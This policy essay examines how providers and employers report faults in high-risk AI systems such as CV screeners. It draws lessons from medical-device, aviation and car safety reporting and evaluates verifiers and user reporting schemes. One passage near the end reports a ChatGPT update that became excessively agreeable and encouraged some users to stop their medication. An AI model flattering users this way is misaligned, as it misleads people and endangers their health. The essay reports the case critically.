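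The auditor can also check the reports against court judgments, regulators' decisions, news stories and applicants' public posts. From these, the auditor lists every known dispute about the employer's use of the screener and looks for each one in the reports. If only two of five are there, the reports are seriously incomplete. Finding no public disputes proves little, since few rejected applicants go to court or to a newspaper.

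Auditors should also check how the provider handles reports. With the provider's agreement, a recruiter could report an invented anomaly while an auditor times how long the report takes to reach an engineer. The auditor could also count how many real anomaly reports the provider acknowledged on time, explained or acted on. If a provider received 60 anomaly reports in a year and neither explained nor corrected anything, it is probably not reading them.

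### Hospitals and the makers of medical devices

Lawmakers have imposed comparable duties on three other industries, which offer evidence about how well such reporting works.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals | Deaths linked to a device | Manufacturer and regulator | 10 working days |
| US hospitals | Serious injuries linked to a device | Manufacturer | 10 working days |
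| US device manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Regulator | Usually 30 days |
| EU airlines | Events that endangered an aircraft or could have | Aircraft designer and authority | 72 hours |
| Larger US carmakers | Counts of complaints and claims | Regulator | Every quarter |

Hospitals and device manufacturers are the closest parallel to deployers and providers. GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, covered ten types of device in *Medical Devices* (1987), when no federal law required hospitals to report. Hospital staff told manufacturers about only 51 per cent of the problems with defective equipment, and made 83 per cent of reports orally, without formally documenting them. If the two figures describe the same reports, fewer than one problem in ten led to a formally documented report.

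Congress made hospital reporting on medical devices compulsory in 1990, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA Finds Lapses in Reporting of Patient Harm*. The rules now cover deaths and serious injuries, but hospitals may choose whether to report a malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. A hospital can therefore lawfully leave many near misses unreported.

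Even compulsory reporting failed in the case of power morcellators, devices that cut up tissue so surgeons can remove it through a small incision. If a patient has an undetected cancer of the womb, a morcellator can spread it. GAO found in 2017 that the FDA had cleared the first such device in 1991 but received its first reports of the devices spreading cancer only in December 2013. Between 1980 and 2012, researchers published 30 articles that mentioned the risk of spreading tissue or the need to remove every fragment. According to The Cancer Letter, manufacturers and doctors at prominent hospitals knew of the harm, but nobody told the FDA until a patient reported her own case.

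One reason was the definition of what to report. According to Fierce Biotech's *Flaws in adverse event reporting kept power morcellators in use*, some health care providers told GAO that they would not have considered the spread of a hidden cancer an adverse event, because they thought the term covered only a device's failure to cut up and remove tissue. A recruiter could similarly think that a screener that rejects everyone with a career break is working properly, since the employer turned that setting on. A list of anomalies with examples is therefore safer than a duty to report "malfunctions".

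In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals because of reports that morcellators had spread cancer there or that contaminated endoscopes had spread infections (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2016). Twelve of them had failed to report deaths or injuries promptly (KFF Health News, *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*). Some lacked adequate reporting procedures or had not trained their staff, and the FDA said it believed these hospitals were not unique (Becker's Hospital Review).

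The FDA picked hospitals where it expected trouble, so 12 out of 17 can't be used as an estimate for all American hospitals. The method is still worth copying, because an authority that starts from known harm and checks whether anyone reported it will find gaps that it could never find by reading the reports.

More recent evidence suggests that individual staff often do not report events either. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45 per cent had encountered an adverse event involving a device and about 17 per cent had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of surveys with widely varying results, so they support only the rough conclusion that most professionals who encounter such an event have never reported one.

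Manufacturers often report late. Everhart and colleagues analysed about 4.4 million initial reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022, and found that 71 per cent arrived within 30 days, according to Physician's Weekly. More than 400,000 arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event (BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*). A fixed legal deadline evidently does not ensure timely reporting unless someone checks that manufacturers meet it.

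Manufacturers submit more than 95 per cent of the reports in the FDA's database, according to RAPS's account of the same study. Hospitals may still be reporting problems, since they send reports of serious injuries to the manufacturer, which must pass them on. But the FDA depends heavily on the company that sells the device.

### AI-enabled medical devices

The same database contains reports on medical devices that use AI. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 such devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of the reports, but in their table the top four product categories account for only 82 per cent. A system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose app together account for 594 reports.

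These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers may just be more diligent about reporting, and that the database does not record how often people use each device.

Many reports also lack basic facts. All 943 omitted the location of the event, and 32 per cent omitted its date, compared with 22 per cent for medical devices in general. Two reports recorded deaths that, according to their own descriptions, were unrelated to the device. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged that 25 per cent might involve the AI. Another 34.5 per cent contained too little information to tell.

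Some AI faults are invisible in any single case, so better forms would not solve every problem. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because one in five patients with that prediction should be healthy, but together the predictions are far too high. Doctors may also ignore a device they find useless without reporting it. Counting overrides could reveal the useless device, and comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal the inaccurate one, so there is good reason to collect regular figures as well as incident reports.

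In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined how well the absence of reports indicates safety. Of 903 AI-enabled devices, 826 had no report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from regulators in 18 European countries. Yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, just over half of the 43 recalls in the study.

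Reports were still informative, since 27 per cent of the 77 devices with a report or notice were recalled, compared with 2.7 per cent of the others. Part of that difference may arise because some notices announced the recall itself rather than warning of a problem in advance. A provider should take a report of a problem seriously, but treat the absence of reports as only weak evidence that a system is working well.

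Researchers also have trouble finding the relevant reports. The standard names for medical devices include no code for AI, so *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* relied partly on manual searches of different regulators' databases. Every report about a high-risk AI system should therefore carry the same identifier for the product and its version, whoever receives it.

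### Airlines and aircraft designers

EU airlines must report safety problems to the organisation that designed the aircraft and to the aviation authority. The duty covers events that could have endangered an aircraft, so it includes far more near misses than the AI Act's rules on serious incidents. Under Regulation 376/2014, an airline whose analysis identifies a safety risk must also send the authority preliminary findings within 30 days and normally its final findings within three months. The designer must analyse the reports it receives and notify the EU's aviation safety agency of possible unsafe conditions. The agency can then order every operator of that aircraft type to correct the fault.

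Under the regulation, an airline generally may not punish employees for honest mistakes that they disclose, although this protection does not cover wilful misconduct or extreme recklessness. Organisations must also check the quality of the data in their reporting systems.

Even in aviation, an incomplete report can have fatal consequences. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew landed safely. According to Indonesian investigators, however, the crew did not record in the maintenance log that a stall warning had continued throughout the flight or that they had used an emergency procedure to regain control. The aircraft crashed the next day, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing, the aircraft's designer, was also late in telling airlines that a warning about disagreement between two such sensors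 did not work on most of these aircraft. It had known since 2017 but told them only after the crash.

Two features of the aviation system would suit AI well. Sending the authority a copy of a report makes it harder for the designer to ignore, and protecting employees gives them less reason to hide mistakes. But airlines and designers also know that a crash will bring an investigation and could ruin their business. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant triggers no investigation, so similar rules would probably produce less reporting from employers than from airlines.

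### Carmakers' quarterly counts and the ignition switch

The nearest equivalent to the minimum report is the American early-warning system for cars. Congress created it in 2000 after tyre failures on Ford vehicles killed many people. Larger carmakers must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quarterly counts of customer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and reports from the field. They must also list claims involving deaths and injuries, and state how many vehicles they made. Unlike the FDA's database, the system therefore has the denominators NHTSA needs to compare rates across similar models.

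These figures did not prevent a deadly failure at General Motors (GM). The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers had encountered the problem by the time the Cobalt went on sale in 2004, but according to an inquiry GM later commissioned, staff treated stalling as a matter of customer convenience, not safety. GM began recalling the cars only in February 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

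In 2007 a NHTSA official proposed investigating why airbags in these cars were failing to inflate, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. The official noted that comparable cars did not have the same pattern, but a NHTSA panel decided not to investigate. The agency already had a state trooper's report that linked an airbag failure to the ignition switch, but the US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2015 that staff had overlooked it. The inspector general also found that the agency did not check that carmakers' figures were complete, and that it sorted the thousands of parts in a car into only about two dozen categories.

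The GM case supports collecting counts, which helped one official find the pattern. It also shows that categories can separate a cause from its effect, because the people reading the data treated airbags and ignition switches as different subjects. With the CV screener, an employer might file complaints from parents under "career breaks" and a recruiter's anomaly report under "dates read incorrectly", although the same fault caused both. Someone who understands the product should therefore read the descriptions as well as the totals.

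Carmakers did not always send complete figures either. Honda admitted in 2014 that it had left 1,729 claims about deaths and injuries out of its reports over 11 years, and agreed to pay $70 million in penalties for this and other reporting failures. It blamed data-entry and programming errors, among other causes. Comparing its legal department's claims files with its quarterly reports should have revealed a gap that large much sooner.

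### What 480 public incidents reveal

There is little comparable evidence about AI outside medicine. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure whether monitoring and reporting are visible when AI systems fail. They began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other unsuitable cases, which left 480.

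They then used a program to search the text and other data on each incident for signs of compliance with nine provisions, including Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act. For example, the program looked for words about monitoring and for how someone had discovered the problem. It classified 77.1 per cent of the incidents as non-compliant with Article 72, on post-market monitoring. It found no evidence of reporting in 82.9 per cent of the incidents that the researchers considered subject to Article 73, on serious incidents.

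These figures do not show that the companies broke the law. The AI Act's monitoring duties had not begun when most of the incidents occurred, and many took place outside the EU. More importantly, a news article about a faulty AI system rarely describes the provider's monitoring plan or its confidential reports to an authority. If all 480 companies had monitored their systems carefully but only one article in ten mentioned it, 90 per cent of cases would still have shown no evidence of monitoring.

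Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation can reflect either a failure to act or a limit of the public record, but they treat it inconsistently. Under the GDPR, they classified 92.2 per cent of the relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence, whereas under Article 72 they mostly counted missing evidence as non-compliance. They have not yet compared the program's classifications with legal experts' judgements.

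Companies had detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, and the program classified 87.5 per cent of these as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of the other 456. However, the method of detection was itself part of the compliance test, so part of this large difference was built in. The database also omits most problems that companies found and corrected before anyone else noticed.

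The study better supports the more modest conclusion that outsiders usually cannot tell from public sources whether anyone was monitoring a system that failed. It cannot measure private reporting between providers and deployers, because that would require access to both companies' records.

### When neither company wants to know

Most of the checks above assume that the provider or the employer wants accurate reports, but both may be better off without them. Suppose they suspect that the CV screener misreads foreign degrees. Investigating, correcting the fault and rechecking old applications would cost them €300,000. If they do nothing, there is a 5 per cent chance that an outsider will discover the fault, which would cost them €2 million in compensation and lost business.

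> Looking is cheaper if: chance of outside discovery × cost of discovery > cost of looking and correcting

Doing nothing costs the companies €100,000 on average, which is €200,000 less than looking and enforcing the reporting clause in their contract. Looking becomes cheaper only once the chance of discovery exceeds 15 per cent.

The calculation leaves out some of the benefits of knowing about faults. An employer that learns its screener misreads degrees can stop losing good candidates, and a provider with a better product can win customers from its competitors. These benefits are probably enough to make companies investigate faults that cost the employer money. They are much smaller when the employer has hundreds of good applicants for each job, because it can reject many of them unfairly and still fill the post.

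The morcellator case fits this explanation, since people at both the manufacturers and the hospitals knew of the harm and neither reported it. Rite Aid's lack of interest in how often its facial recognition was wrong fits it too. But failures that became public are not a representative sample, and nobody knows how many providers and deployers behave this way. The case for outside scrutiny holds whatever the share, because affected persons cannot tell which companies are honest.

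### Reporting directly to authorities

A deployer could send its reports to a public authority as well as to the provider, as EU airlines do. The authority could then compare providers, notice when one ignores a fault, and order a correction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which concerns the most advanced AI models, describes a government system for reporting adverse events as a critical first step towards using data to judge the benefits and costs of regulation.

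Evidence from cars and medical devices suggests that receiving reports is easier than using them. NHTSA had relevant information about the ignition switch for years, and the FDA received an average of about 110,000 device reports a month in the period Everhart and colleagues studied. If 1,000 providers of high-risk AI systems each had 30 deployers that reported monthly, authorities would receive 360,000 reports a year.

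Protecting those who report honestly, as aviation does, would reduce deployers' fear that their figures could lead to a fine. But aviation's protections developed over decades and depend on authorities keeping their word.

As a reasonable compromise, deployers could send routine counts only to the provider, which would have to keep them and show them to the authority on request. Deployers would still report possible serious incidents and risks to both the provider and the authority, as Article 26 provides. The authority could inspect a few providers at random each year and compare their records with complaints, court cases and press reports. This would require far fewer staff than reading every report and would still raise the chance that an outsider discovers a hidden fault.

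### Independent verification bodies

An *independent verification organisation* is a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Its main advantage here is that it could see both the provider's and the deployer's records. Kalkar and colleagues argue that it needs the developer's design documents, test results and version records, and the deployer's logs, complaints, incident records and evidence of how staff oversee the system. With these, it could recalculate the override rate, match complaints to system versions, and check whether the provider acted on the deployer's reports.

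Verifiers may not get access to the records they need. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm and failed to give state auditors complete and timely information. They propose that a neutral authority settle disputes over access and that verifiers be able to report a finding of "insufficient evidence". A company that withheld its complaints register would then receive that finding instead of a pass.

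They also suggest giving different readers different versions of the findings. An employer would learn how the screener performs on that employer's applicants, but would not see the provider's trade secrets. The public would get a short statement of what the verifier tested, what it concluded and what it could not examine.

Current American laws require far less than this. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state recognise verification organisations, but it does not require any developer or deployer to use one. Connecticut has begun a pilot with up to five organisations. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but only of large developers of frontier models and only for catastrophic risks. None of these laws would require anyone to check whether an employer reports complaints about a CV screener.

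Verifiers can also lose their independence if the provider chooses and pays them, because they then have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Kalkar and colleagues recommend separating payment from evaluation. They also warn that qualified evaluators are few and that many share social and professional circles with AI company staff.

There is still little evidence that such bodies would improve reporting. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a process in which outsiders interview everyone from managers to affected communities, examine data and test results, and recommend improvements. They tried it on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The process identified specific problems with the tools, but the researchers call for larger and longer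 studies. The trial also involved cooperative organisations, so its success reveals little about how the process would work with companies that prefer not to know about problems with their tools.

Verifiers need not check every deployer every year. Suppose ten of the CV screener's 30 employers seriously under-report. A verifier that visited five employers at random each year would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. Each employer would have a one-in-six chance of a visit each year, just above the 15 per cent at which looking became cheaper than not looking in the earlier example. This comparison assumes that a visit would uncover the fault.

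### Letting affected people report

The last alternative, *aggregated individual reporting*, bypasses both companies. People who have dealt with an AI system report their experiences to the organisation that runs the scheme, which analyses the reports together to find patterns. The aim is to evaluate the system, not only to settle each case as an ordinary complaints desk would.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes a case in which social media served as an informal reporting system. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and it even encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users posted so many examples online that the company withdrew the update about a week later. This worked because the problem affected many people and the examples were entertaining to share. A CV screener that misreads Romanian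 degrees would affect far fewer people, and they could not easily see that others had the same problem.

Organised schemes can find less visible patterns. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare, which collects data on drivers' pay from ride-hailing apps, helped drivers to organise and contributed to legislation.

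These schemes have serious weaknesses. Some people will report false or exaggerated experiences, and many others will never hear of the scheme. A provider that runs one can keep the results secret, while an outside group may run out of money, as several have. Rejected applicants also often don't know which product screened them. The notices that employers will have to give under Article 26 could solve this if they named the screener and its provider and linked to the scheme, but the article doesn't expressly require that.

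Individual reports are therefore a poor basis for calculating error rates, but they can be useful for checking the provider's and deployer's figures. They provide a second list of complaints that neither company controls. If 25 applicants told an outside scheme that they had complained to an employer, and only ten of them appeared in the employer's register, the scheme would have good reason to question the employer's figures. With the applicants' consent, it could pass the other 15 cases to the market surveillance authority, which can demand the employer's records.
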